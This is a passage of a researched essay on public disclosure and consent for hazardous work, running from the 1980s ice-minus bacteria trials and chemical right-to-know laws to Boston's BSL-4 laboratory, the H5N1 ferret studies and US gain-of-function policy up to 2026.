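
*Pseudomonas syringae*, a bacterium common on leaves, worsens frost damage by making a protein that ice crystals form around. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, plant pathologists at the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene for this protein. They hoped the altered strain, nicknamed "ice-minus", would crowd out the natural one and protect plants from light frosts. Similar strains arise naturally by mutation.

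The NIH announced the plan in the Federal Register, the government's daily bulletin, in September 1982 and invited comments, but received none. Its advisory committee endorsed the plan by seven votes to five, with two abstentions, after members raised concerns about the lack of information and possible effects on rainfall. The NIH director postponed a decision. The scientists cut the number of sites from six to one, and the committee then voted 19 to 0 in favour.

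In September 1983 the Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, and several allies sued. A judge stopped the test in May 1984, about a week before it was due. The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the order in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985). Federal law required the NIH to assess the test's environmental effects, but the judges found that it had discussed the spread of the bacteria in only one sentence, copied almost word for word from the scientists' application. According to that sentence, wind or insects might carry a few bacteria away, but the committee had not considered what those bacteria might do.

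The university complained that the opponents had ignored the chance to comment. The D.C. Circuit heard them anyway because the issue was so important to the public. It did not find the bacteria dangerous, and it lifted the lower court's ban on other releases.

### Fifty trees on a roof

Advanced Genetic Sciences, of Oakland, California, held a licence to the Berkeley process and wanted to sell the bacteria as "Frostban". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had begun to regulate such tests as pesticide trials. In November 1985 it approved a trial on 2,400 strawberry plants, covering a fifth of an acre and surrounded by 15 metres of bare soil. In its announcement, the EPA (1985) gave the location only as "the central coast area of California". The only commenter it listed, apart from government bodies and its own advisers, was a lawyer for Rifkin's foundation.

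The plot was in Monterey County, within half a mile of homes. The company had not consulted local officials and never published an exact date. Residents complained when they found out, and at a hearing in January 1986 the company offered to wait 30 days and move the plot elsewhere in the county. The county supervisors instead voted unanimously in February to ban the test for 45 days, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Monterey County Supervisors Ban Altered Bacterium*. State officials threatened to sue, because California counties generally could not regulate pesticides. The county's lawyer replied that the county could control where people kept living things, and that a duck that ate snails was still a duck even if called a pesticide.

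That same month, news came out that a year earlier the company had injected the bacteria into about 50 fruit trees on the roof of its headquarters without telling the EPA. The agency required notice of any outdoor test so that it could decide whether to demand a permit. Company officials said they had believed the bacteria were contained beneath the bark. The EPA answered that the bacteria could leak out in sap and travel on insects, according to Synapse's *Genetic Releases Fuel Controversy* (1986). One tree had also developed a canker, a plant disease, which the company left out of its permit application. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sends biotech industry a warning to obey federal rules* reported that the agency accused the company of knowingly falsifying the application, proposed a $20,000 fine and suspended the permit.

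According to a 1988 review by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the EPA later reduced the fine to $13,000 and amended the complaint to allege that the company had failed to give adequate details of its testing method. But in April 1986 Monterey County's supervisors had banned such experiments for a year, so the company had to find another county.

### The tests of 1987, and what secrecy cost

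The company sought local approval before its next attempt, and in March 1987 Contra Costa County's supervisors approved a site outside Brentwood, a town of about 6,000. On 23 April a judge refused to stop the test, finding "no credible evidence" that it could do harm. Vandals uprooted many of the strawberry plants that night, but the company sprayed the plot the next morning. *Testing The Future* (Baskin, 1987) describes a scientist in a white "moonsuit", which state officials had insisted on, surrounded by reporters and some 60 air-sampling pumps. No problems appeared, and treated plants survived temperatures several degrees colder than untreated plants did.

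Lindow planted treated potatoes at a university field station near Tulelake, by the Oregon border, on 29 April. An activist quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1986) had called the town the "Alamogordo of the Genetics Age", a reference to the Trinity bomb test. Many local farmers worried that buyers would boycott their potatoes. A boycott could lose them money even if the bacteria were safe, so proof of safety did not fully resolve their concern.

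Advanced Genetic Sciences lost its first permit and was fined because of its secrecy, which also contributed to the loss of the Monterey site. It is less clear how much the secrecy delayed the company's test, which took place 17 months after the EPA first approved it. Lindow had concealed nothing comparable, yet he had waited since 1982 and planted five days after the company sprayed. Lawsuits, local fears and confusion among federal agencies delayed both projects.

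Other developers told people earlier and had less trouble. Rohm and Haas, a chemical company, briefed federal, state and local representatives before it announced trials of caterpillar-resistant tobacco in Mississippi and Florida in 1986, then gave presentations to residents on the day of the announcement. A Sierra Club member told OTA that the local presentation had raised no grave concerns. BioTechnica International met residents of Pepin County, Wisconsin, and printed answers to 21 of their questions. The comparison is imperfect, since tobacco plants are easier to contain than bacteria and the Wisconsin site was far from any city. Openness also did not prevent delays, as BioTechnica could not tell its bacteria apart from others in the soil and the EPA's concerns about monitoring held up the test.

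In 1986, the Office of Technology Assessment commissioned a national survey of 1,273 adults. The results suggest vague reassurance is a poor way to win public support. When asked about a new organism that would raise farm production, 55% would accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing a local plant or fish species, but 45% would accept a risk described as "unknown, but very remote". About a third opposed a test in their own community, even if it posed no direct risk to people and a very remote risk to the local environment. Only 5% thought voters or communities should decide on large-scale commercial releases, while 37% preferred a government agency.

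Companies also adapted to public opposition. Crop Genetics International briefed local politicians and held town meetings before its trials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*. Mycogen avoided most of the dispute by killing its engineered bacteria before spraying them. Monterey County eventually wrote a permanent rule for its coastal zone that requires a county permit for such tests and normally keeps them at least a mile from occupied homes. Applicants must show the county what they sent to federal and state regulators, except for trade secrets, and must guarantee that they can pay for damage.

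### From Seveso and Bhopal to a right to know

Factories had endangered their neighbours for much longer than biotechnology companies had. On 10 July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic compound. Officials did not start evacuating the worst-affected area until 26 July. Many children developed chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease.

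The European Community adopted the first Seveso Directive in 1982. It required operators of especially hazardous plants to report to the authorities, and governments to make sure that people an accident might affect knew the safety measures and what to do. Each country could largely decide how to inform them. After a warehouse fire near Basel poisoned the Rhine in 1986, a 1988 amendment required that neighbours receive this information without having to ask for it. A new version in 1996 also let the public comment on plans for new plants and for building near existing ones.

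The United States passed its right-to-know law after a much deadlier accident. On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, and killed thousands of people. Doctors did not know what they were treating, and few residents knew that a wet cloth over the face might help. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. In August 1985, a leak from another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital, which made it hard for Congress to treat Bhopal as a foreign problem.

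The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 created local committees of officials, firefighters, journalists, residents and companies to plan for chemical accidents. Companies must tell these committees what hazardous chemicals they store, report dangerous releases at once and follow up in writing. Manufacturers must also report their routine emissions of listed chemicals each year, and the EPA publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. A company can withhold a chemical's exact name as a trade secret, but it must justify the claim and give the name to a doctor who needs it to treat a patient. Citizens can sue a company that fails to file.

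None of this lets neighbours veto the plant. The Act's inventory of stored hazards also leaves out chemicals used in a research laboratory under a qualified person's supervision. Someone living between a paint factory and a university laboratory could therefore look up the factory's solvents but not the laboratory's. The exemption spares scientists from listing thousands of small bottles, which usually pose little hazard. That reasoning doesn't hold for something that can multiply after it escapes, because a small amount can become a large one.

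### Notice between states, and the Aarhus Convention

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April. By then radiation alarms had gone off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September. It covers only accidents that could spread significant radiation across a border. Under the convention, notice of an accident involving nuclear weapons is voluntary.

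The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident depends on governments being willing to admit accidents. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced the most likely source to the southern Urals in Russia. Russia denied responsibility, and no country ever gave notice of an accident.

Mostly European countries signed the Aarhus Convention in Denmark in 1998, and the United States never joined. The convention gives members of the public the right to obtain environmental information from public authorities without giving a reason, to take part in decisions about listed projects such as power stations and chemical works, and to go to court if officials refuse either. Officials must invite participation while all options are still open and take "due account" of the result, but they do not need the public's consent. For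 releases of genetically modified organisms, the original text required participation only as far as was "feasible and appropriate".

| | Who must tell whom | What | When | What may stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso rules, as of 1996 | Operators tell authorities; authorities see that neighbours are told | Hazards, safety measures and what to do in an accident | In advance, and again at least every five years | Commercial and personal confidences, public security, defence |
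| US right-to-know act, 1986 | Companies tell local and state emergency bodies, fire departments and the EPA | Stored chemicals, accidental releases, routine emissions | Every year; at once for accidental releases | Names of trade-secret chemicals; storage locations, on request |
| Early notification convention, 1986 | A state tells affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency | Time, place and nature of the accident, and how radiation may spread | "Forthwith" | Weapons accidents; recipients must also protect details given in confidence |
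| Aarhus Convention, 1998 | Public authorities tell anyone who asks, and people under threat | Environmental information and planned projects | Within one month, or two for complex requests; at once if a threat is imminent | Defence, public security and commercial secrets, among others |

Aarhus limits the commercial exception. A company's confidentiality cannot justify withholding information about emissions that matters for protecting the environment.

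### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

The Toxics Release Inventory was the first large test of whether publicity alone could reduce a hazard. In 1988, just before the first reports were due, the chief executive of Monsanto promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90%. Over the next decade, American manufacturers' reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by more than 40%.

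That figure probably overstates the law's effect. There were no comparable reports from before 1987 and no similar group of factories that the law didn't cover, and Congress tightened air pollution rules in 1990. Companies also estimate their own emissions. Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?*, traced some large reported reductions in waste to changes in what factories counted as waste, such as reclassifying recycling as part of production. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, studied Massachusetts factories that stopped reporting a chemical because they used less than the legal threshold. Their remaining emissions were no longer counted, which could explain as much as 40% of the apparent decline there. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' reports with government air monitors and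 found that large reported drops did not always match the measurements.

Investors did react to the first figures. In *Pollution as News* (1995), Hamilton studied 436 listed companies on the day in June 1989 when the EPA released the data. Their shares did about 0.3% worse that day than he predicted from their past relationship with the market, an average loss of $4.1 million per company. This shows that the figures were news to investors, but not that any company polluted less as a result.

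In *Information as Regulation*, Konar and Cohen (1997) followed the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most and found that they later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. This fits the theory that embarrassment leads managers to cut emissions, but the evidence comes from the same self-reported figures, and companies with unusually bad numbers in one year often improve without outside pressure.

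Bennear and Olmstead (2008) had a better comparison in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to report each year on contaminants in their water and any breaches of federal standards. Those serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to customers, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods, such as a newspaper notice. Bennear and Olmstead compared how violations changed among large and small suppliers, using data on 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the mailing requirement reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

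This design controls for trends that affected all suppliers equally, but not for changes that affected only large ones, such as new investment or closer inspection. The study also covers only one state. Since small suppliers had to prepare reports too, it mainly measures the effect of mailing reports to customers rather than leaving them where few people will look, which may be especially useful to anyone designing a notification rule.

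Notice can also change what the people at risk do. Graff Zivin, Neidell and Schlenker (2011), in *Water Quality Violations and Avoidance Behavior*, matched water violations with a grocery chain's sales in northern California and Nevada. Bottled water sales rose by 22% when the violation involved microbes and by 17% when it involved chemicals or elements such as arsenic. People can act on a warning when a cheap precaution is available, but a family that lives beside a chemical plant has fewer options. None of these studies measured whether notice made a rare disaster less likely.

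### Worst cases in the reading room

In 1990 Congress required plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to estimate how far a toxic cloud or explosion from their worst possible accident could reach, and how many people lived within that distance in every direction. At 123 plants, the area at risk contained more than a million people. An actual accident would likely harm fewer people than these counts suggest, since a cloud drifts only one way.

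The EPA planned to put about 15,000 of these plans online in 1999. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national list would help terrorists choose targets. In August 1999 Congress temporarily exempted the scenarios from the Freedom of Information Act, and a year later the EPA and the Justice Department settled on supervised reading rooms, requiring the government to open at least 50 around the country. Visitors must show identification. They read paper copies and may take notes but not make photocopies. Each visitor may read the scenarios for ten plants a month, plus any plants that could affect the area where the visitor lives or works.

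This arrangement was in place before the attacks of 11 September 2001, although people often date it to them. The worst-case scenarios were already missing from the plans on the EPA's website. After the attacks, the agency took down the rest of the plans, including accident histories and safety measures.

The reading rooms were a sensible attempt to inform residents, who mostly want to know about the plant nearby, without helping attackers, who would benefit from ranking every plant in the country. But with 50 rooms, many residents would have to travel a long way to learn about a factory near their homes. A researcher limited to ten plants a month would need 125 years to compare all 15,000. Determined attackers could still find many of the largest plants from maps, trade directories or the road. Removing the hazard avoids this trade-off between informing residents and helping attackers. Soon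 after the September 11 attacks, Washington's main sewage works replaced its railcars of chlorine with a form of bleach that cannot drift across the city as a gas.

Texas later limited public access to reports filed under the 1986 law, also on security grounds. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people, most of them firefighters and other emergency responders. The company had reported to the state that it stored up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, but federal investigators found that the firefighters had not understood that it could detonate. In 2014 the Texas attorney general, Greg Abbott, ruled that state officials could withhold such reports from the public because terrorists might use them. He suggested that residents could instead drive around and ask companies what they stored.

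## Pathogen laboratories and gain-of-function research, 2002 to 2026

Officials planning for a chemical plant's worst accident draw a circle around the plant and must warn the people who live inside it. That method doesn't work for a laboratory that grows a virus able to spread from person to person, because an infected worker can carry the virus far from the site. In December 2003, a scientist in Taiwan caught SARS in a high-containment laboratory and flew to a conference in Singapore before falling ill. Nobody else caught the disease, but if someone had, the first might have been another passenger on the plane, whom a letter to every address near the laboratory would not have reached.

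### What the containment levels measure

Laboratories now use four *biosafety levels*, BSL-1 to BSL-4. These resemble levels P1 to P4 in the 1976 guidelines for recombinant DNA, but staff at BSL-4, the highest level, may also work in sealed suits. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* counts 38 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide in 2010 and 2011. BSL-3 laboratories are far more common, and the United States alone had 1,362 in 2008.

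A higher biosafety level (BSL) does not always mean more danger to the public. Biologists assign a pathogen to BSL-4 mainly because it is deadly and has no treatment. Ebola is a BSL-4 pathogen, although it spreads mostly through direct contact with infected people. The 1918 influenza virus and the SARS virus need only BSL-3, even though both can spread through the air.

Between 2004 and 2010, US laboratories sent the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) 639 reports of possible releases. Eleven of them involved infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else. But many laboratory infections involve bacteria that seldom pass between people, so this record is weak evidence of the risk from a contagious virus. In the late 1970s Janet Parker, a medical photographer who had no part in smallpox research, caught the disease while working one floor above a laboratory that studied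 it at the University of Birmingham in England. She was the last person known to die of smallpox.

### A BSL-4 laboratory in the South End

In October 2002, a year after someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, the NIH asked for proposals to build a laboratory for the most dangerous pathogens. Boston University's medical centre offered a site on Albany Street, between the South End and Roxbury, crowded neighbourhoods with many poor and minority residents. The NIH awarded the centre $128 million in September 2003. State and city agencies then approved the project. Boston University Medical Center's *Zoning Commission Board Approves BioSquare II and Biosafety Lab* (2005) announced the last city approval needed for construction, on 12 January 2005, and credited "a significant public outreach and review process".

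That outreach had not mentioned that three of the university's researchers caught tularemia, or rabbit fever, during 2004 from a strain they believed to be harmless. The university told health officials that November, but the public learned of the infections only the following January, after the zoning vote. Tularemia does not spread between people, so the neighbours were in little danger, but they had just gone through a public review of a much riskier laboratory without hearing about the applicant's latest accident. The city afterwards began requiring high-containment laboratories to get permits from the Boston Public Health Commission, its health department.

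Ten residents sued in state court. The developer's environmental report had used anthrax, which is not contagious, as its worst case. A judge ruled in August 2006 that the report was inadequate because it never considered the escape of a contagious pathogen, or whether such an escape would do less harm at a less crowded site. Smith (2007), in *Judge's remarks irk BU biolab opponents*, reported that when the case reached the state's highest court, Chief Justice Margaret Marshall likened the campaign to a not-in-my-backyard squabble. Her court still ruled for the residents in December 2007. Eliason and Richmond (2008), in *Supreme Judicial Court Finds MEPA Certification Arbitrary*, called the decision unusual because courts normally give the state official who approves such reports wide discretion.

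The NIH had meanwhile written a new risk assessment, which an 11-member committee of the National Research Council judged "not sound and credible". One of the committee's criticisms suggests that consultation does not always improve a safety study. The NIH had worked with residents to choose which pathogens to analyse. The National Research Council's *Technical Input on the National Institutes of Health's Draft Supplementary Risk Assessments* (2007) praised the effort but found that it had apparently produced a list without a true worst case, because the list left out pathogens that spread readily. Residents can say which outcomes they fear, but they may need help identifying the pathogens that could cause them.

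The third assessment, completed in July 2012, was 2,700 pages long. It covered 13 pathogens, including SARS and the 1918 influenza, and compared Boston with a suburban site in Massachusetts and a rural one in New Hampshire. It concluded that an escape would probably cause no onward infections during the laboratory's 50-year life, and that the risk in Boston was "generally slightly greater" than at the other sites, but not substantially. The part about deliberate attacks was sealed.

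In *Allen et al v. National Institutes of Health et al*, the federal judge Patti Saris (2013) accepted this study and refused to block the funding. Federal law required the NIH to take a "hard look" at the consequences, and she found that it had. She did not have to decide whether Boston was the wisest place. The residents' lawsuits had won them a much better account of the risk, but the agency still chose the site. No court had stopped construction, and the building had been finished since 2008, so the officials who compared the sites were in much the same position as those who licensed the completed Fermi 1 reactor.

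The city still had two chances to refuse. In 2014 the council voted eight to five against a ban on BSL-4 research, according to Boston University's *NEIDL Takes Two Steps toward Full Operation*. The Public Health Commission did not permit BSL-4 work until December 2017, 14 years after the grant. Supporters of the laboratory can fairly count the delay as a loss, since the worst Ebola epidemic on record began and ended during it. But much of the delay was due to the time the NIH needed to produce a risk study that other scientists would accept.

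### The ferret experiments of 2011

Boston's residents at least knew about the plan to build a laboratory, but hardly anyone outside two research groups knew about the best-known *gain-of-function* experiments until they were over. Such experiments may make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent.

H5N1 bird flu has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it, but it seldom passes from one person to another. Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to know whether mutations could change that. Both had NIH funding and used ferrets, which catch and spread influenza much as people do. Fouchier's group introduced three mutations into H5N1 and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret ten times, until animals in neighbouring cages caught it through the air. Kawaoka's group put a mutated H5N1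 surface protein on the virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic, and the resulting virus also spread between ferrets through the air. The ferrets that caught these viruses through the air did not die of them.

The researchers argued that knowing the mutations would let health officials identify which wild viruses to watch, and would show that a natural H5N1 pandemic was a real threat. Critics replied that surveillance of birds was too patchy for the information to be useful, and that other combinations of mutations might have the same effect. Fouchier described his results at a conference in September 2011. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish both papers without the details needed to repeat the work.

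Flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in January 2012, which lasted a year. A World Health Organization meeting, attended largely by influenza specialists, favoured full publication. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions of the papers, reversed its position and backed full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to six for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full that spring and summer, after the Dutch government had made Fouchier apply for an export licence.

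This argument was mostly about who might read the papers, and far less about who might have caught the virus during the experiments, because they had already finished safely and the board's task was to advise on the manuscripts.

In 2013, a group of 22 virologists wrote to *Science* and *Nature* to say that they wanted to make another bird flu, H7N9, transmissible through the air among mammals. This time the notice came before the work, but it went to other scientists, and the virologists did not ask anyone's permission. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, pointed out that no international rules existed for deciding whether such a project should go ahead.

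### The 2014 pause and the attempt to measure the risk

Three accidents at federal laboratories came to light in the summer of 2014. CDC staff had handled live anthrax that they thought was dead. Workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. A CDC laboratory had sent out a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent or more transmissible through the air, and asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily.

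Marc Lipsitch, who with Galvani had made the ethical case against these experiments, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, published an estimate of the danger in the same year. They began with the infection rate that Lipsitch and Galvani had used, a 0.2% chance per year that a worker in a given BSL-3 laboratory is infected. They put the chance that one such infection spreads widely at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of between 0.01% and about 0.1% that one laboratory starts a pandemic in one year. They assumed the pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, the upper figure being about a fifth of everyone then alive.

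Expected deaths are the chance of a pandemic multiplied by its toll:

| Yearly chance of a pandemic, per laboratory | If it kills 2 million | If it kills 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 200 | 140,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 1.4 million |

*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, reports the published range as 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. That range matches only the bottom row of the table, and the full set of inputs gives a low end of 200. All these figures are averages over a very large number of years, in most of which nobody dies, and a rare catastrophe accounts for the deaths.

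Fouchier started from the same data and concluded that a laboratory like his would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. He objected mainly to the first step, because the 0.2% figure came from BSL-3 laboratories in general, while his own staff took special precautions such as vaccination against H5N1 and sealed cabinets for the infected animals. He was right that an average can mislead about an unusually careful laboratory. But a figure as small as his comes from multiplying the failure rates of the safeguards as if they failed independently, and some accidents disable several at once. For example, a worker who thinks a sample is harmless will not use most of the precautions. That had happened in Boston with tularemia, and the CDC had mislabelled H5N1 only months before.

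The NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, for an independent assessment. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the firm estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident anywhere in this field of American research would cause a pandemic, and a similar risk from deliberate misuse. The top of Gryphon's range for the whole country equals the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for a single laboratory. Two of the firm's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), later called for more research on how laboratory accidents happen, in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*.

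These estimates differ mostly because data are missing, partly due to secrecy about accidents. A public record of incidents and hours worked would help establish how often careful laboratories fail. Better testing might also allow earlier warnings. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, a 2026 study, examines routine tests for laboratory workers, which could detect an infection before the worker feels ill and travels.

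### A review that nobody announced

The biosecurity advisory board held public meetings on the pause and took comments. Its recommendations led to White House guidance in January 2017 and a new review process at the Department of Health and Human Services that December, when the pause ended. Under that process, a group of federal officials had to weigh the risks and benefits of any work likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen before the NIH could fund it.

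The department did not publish the reviewers' names. In 2018 it approved influenza projects at both Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories, and the public learned of this the following February from a journalist at *Science*. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that the public could not judge whether the reviewers were independent or why they had approved the projects. The department replied that grant reviews contain confidential and proprietary material, which may justify removing passages from a review but hardly justifies withholding the fact that it had taken place.

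In December 2019 a trainee's air hose came loose in Kawaoka's laboratory during work with ferrets carrying an engineered H5N1 virus. The NIH's rules call for immediate notice of even a potential exposure at that biosafety level. The university, which had decided that the trainee was not at risk, reported the incident to the NIH two months later.

### The hybrid coronavirus of 2022

An experiment at Boston's laboratory tested the federal system again in October 2022. Scientists there had put the spike protein of the omicron variant, which the coronavirus uses to enter cells, on an early strain of the virus. They wanted to know whether the spike explained why omicron caused milder disease. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice infected with it, while omicron killed none, according to Gillum and Vogel (2022). The mice were bred to be very vulnerable, and the early strain on its own killed all those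 it infected.

Whether this was gain of function depends on which virus the hybrid is compared with. The university compared it with the early strain and said the work had made the virus less dangerous. Critics compared it with omicron, which was then circulating, and saw the hybrid as a more lethal version of omicron.

The laboratory's institutional biosafety committee, which includes local residents, and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the work, but the federal institute that had paid for much of the laboratory had not known about the hybrid. Ronald Corley, the laboratory's director, told STAT that the university did not need NIH clearance because it had used its own money (Branswell, 2022, *BU lab wasn't required to clear potentially controversial study with NIH*). The scientists' paper, however, acknowledged five NIH grants. Waters (2022), writing for the university,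 told the NIH that three of them should not have been listed and that the other two had paid for equipment.

The city learned of the experiment beforehand and could have refused it, while the federal government learned of it afterwards. This is the best evidence that Boston's permit rule, which came out of the long fight over the building, achieved something. But the rule had limits. CBS News' *NIH probes whether Boston University COVID experiments should have triggered review* reported that the commission went back to the application after the story broke. Most Bostonians learned of the work from alarming press reports rather than from anyone who had approved it.

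### The federal rules since 2024

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that combined the 2017 review with older rules on research that criminals or terrorists might misuse. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July, more than ten months late.

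The old policies let officials approve risky work after a review. The new one forbids federal funding for any experiment that has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, helping it evade immunity, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct pathogen. If an experiment only might produce one of these outcomes, a new national review body must advise that it falls outside the ban before it can be funded. Computer-only design work remains eligible for funding unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person.

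| Review | Who sits on it | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity advisory board, in the disputes of 2011 to 2016 | Outside experts, mostly scientists | Its recommendations and much of its debate, though it discussed the ferret papers in private |
| Health department review, from 2017 | Federal officials, unnamed | Nothing when it approved the first projects |
| National review body, under the 2026 policy | Officials and experts in fields from microbiology to ethics and law enforcement | A yearly report on its recommendations, minus sensitive details |
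| Institutional biosafety committee | Staff of the institution and at least two outsiders | Minutes, on request until 2025 and now online |

The new body must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. This is an improvement on 2017, but the policy does not specify that the public will get the list. The policy also reserves no seat on the body for the people at risk. Each institution doing borderline work must set up its own review panel of at least five life scientists. The policy encourages but does not require institutions to add members of the local community, although ordinary biosafety committees have had to include them since 1978.

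An institution that receives federal money must now report risky experiments paid for from other sources. This closes part of the gap exposed by Boston's hybrid virus, but the report is due only once a year, and the government may treat it as confidential business information. Trump's order had asked for a publicly available source of information about such research, and a yearly report on one body's recommendations provides little of that. Laboratories with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the same procedures.

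Scientists have mostly criticized the policy's scope. The American Society for Microbiology said in a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that shutting down research in the policy's broad categories would hinder the response to future outbreaks. The harshest comments appear in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), which the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 republished from another outlet. Gigi Gronvall, who sat on the National Research Council committee that faulted the NIH's 2007 draft on the Boston laboratory, said that the policy was meant to frighten people away from all infectious disease research. Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter rules for over a decade, thought its practical effect so uncertain that it might prove either too lax or too strict. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis,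 which spreads slowly and is treatable, so much of the suspended work has little in common with the ferret experiments.

Those projects stay suspended until agencies issue detailed guidance and the review body is in place. The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for creating the body and 17 November for issuing the guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to create their own panels.

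States can go further than federal funding rules. In 2023, Florida banned research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, regardless of who funds it. Applicants for state or local research money must also tell the funder whether their work fits the definition, but the disclosure doesn't go to people living near a laboratory, who would still have to rely on the ban. A Wisconsin bill to ban similar work at universities, introduced after the air-hose incident became public, did not pass.

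### Minutes, names and accident reports

Biosafety committees have had to show their minutes to anyone who asked, but for decades this requirement worked badly. In 2004 an activist, Edward Hammond, requested minutes from hundreds of committees, and many sent little or nothing. *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson, 2004), a memo from the NIH office in charge, acknowledged a number of queries about public access but noted that the guidelines left the details of minute-taking to the institutions.

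NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) requires institutions to post the approved minutes of every committee meeting since 1 June 2025 on a public website. The NIH also posts each committee's membership. Neighbours no longer have to know that a committee exists and write to it for this information. But the minutes appear after the committee has approved the research, so they help people monitor a laboratory more than influence it.

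In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing the 1976 guidelines. The draft covers all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, including natural pathogens, and applies to privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money. Institutions would have to post every incident report online, even reports of bites and scratches too minor to send to the NIH, according to a table of changes by the NIH (2026). At present, people must request incident reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The draft would also let a single committee member approve some lower-risk experiments, with the approvals listed afterwards. Comments closed on 19 October, and the rules would take effect six months after they are finalized.

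A draft template for the minutes, also from the NIH (2026), would let institutions black out trade secrets, members' home addresses and details that would directly compromise security, but not the pathogens or the names of committee members or lead researchers when these are already public elsewhere. The template has a "Public Comments" section with the sample entry "There were no public comments." The NIH recommends, but would not require, that at least one outside member be present for the committee to do business.

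### Accountability, harassment and help to attackers

People near a laboratory cannot withdraw from its experiments, so disclosure is often the only check they have. Minutes and accident reports can show them that a committee never questions anything or that a laboratory keeps making the same mistake. Doctors who know which organisms a local laboratory grows may also recognise a strange infection sooner. The San Francisco doctors of 1950 did not have that information. Biosafety Now, a campaign group, urged the NIH to make transparency and public involvement central to the new rules and to write them into law, according to an NIH meeting summary (2026).

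Researchers have good reason to fear the attention. In a 2021 survey by *Nature*, 15% of 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19 said they had received death threats. The respondents were not a random sample, but even a much lower rate would deter people from serving on an unpaid committee. The outside members may be most at risk, since a university can protect its staff at work more easily than it can protect a local volunteer. Fear of exposure might also lead committees to write minutes too vague to inform the public.

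Outsiders need names to check for conflicts of interest, and the main complaint about the 2017 reviewers was that this check was impossible. For a community volunteer, though, a published role and a declaration of interests would give neighbours most of what they need. The NIH answers that the names are already public, but that argument is weaker for volunteers than for scientists who publish under their own names, particularly because the NIH itself put the committee rosters online.

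The risk that disclosure will help attackers depends on what the institution discloses. A method for making a virus spread through the air could help someone repeat the work, and floor plans or freezer locations could help a thief. The name of a pathogen or a description of a recent accident would help much less, and grant databases and journals often reveal the pathogen anyway. AI developers make a similar distinction when they publish the result of a hacking test without the exploit. The distinction is harder to maintain for gain-of-function research, because even a short description of a successful experiment shows a skilled reader that it can be done. Fouchier had already revealed that much in a conference talk before the advisory board saw his paper.

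## Colliders, geoengineering and consent to risks that everyone bears, 1983 to 2026

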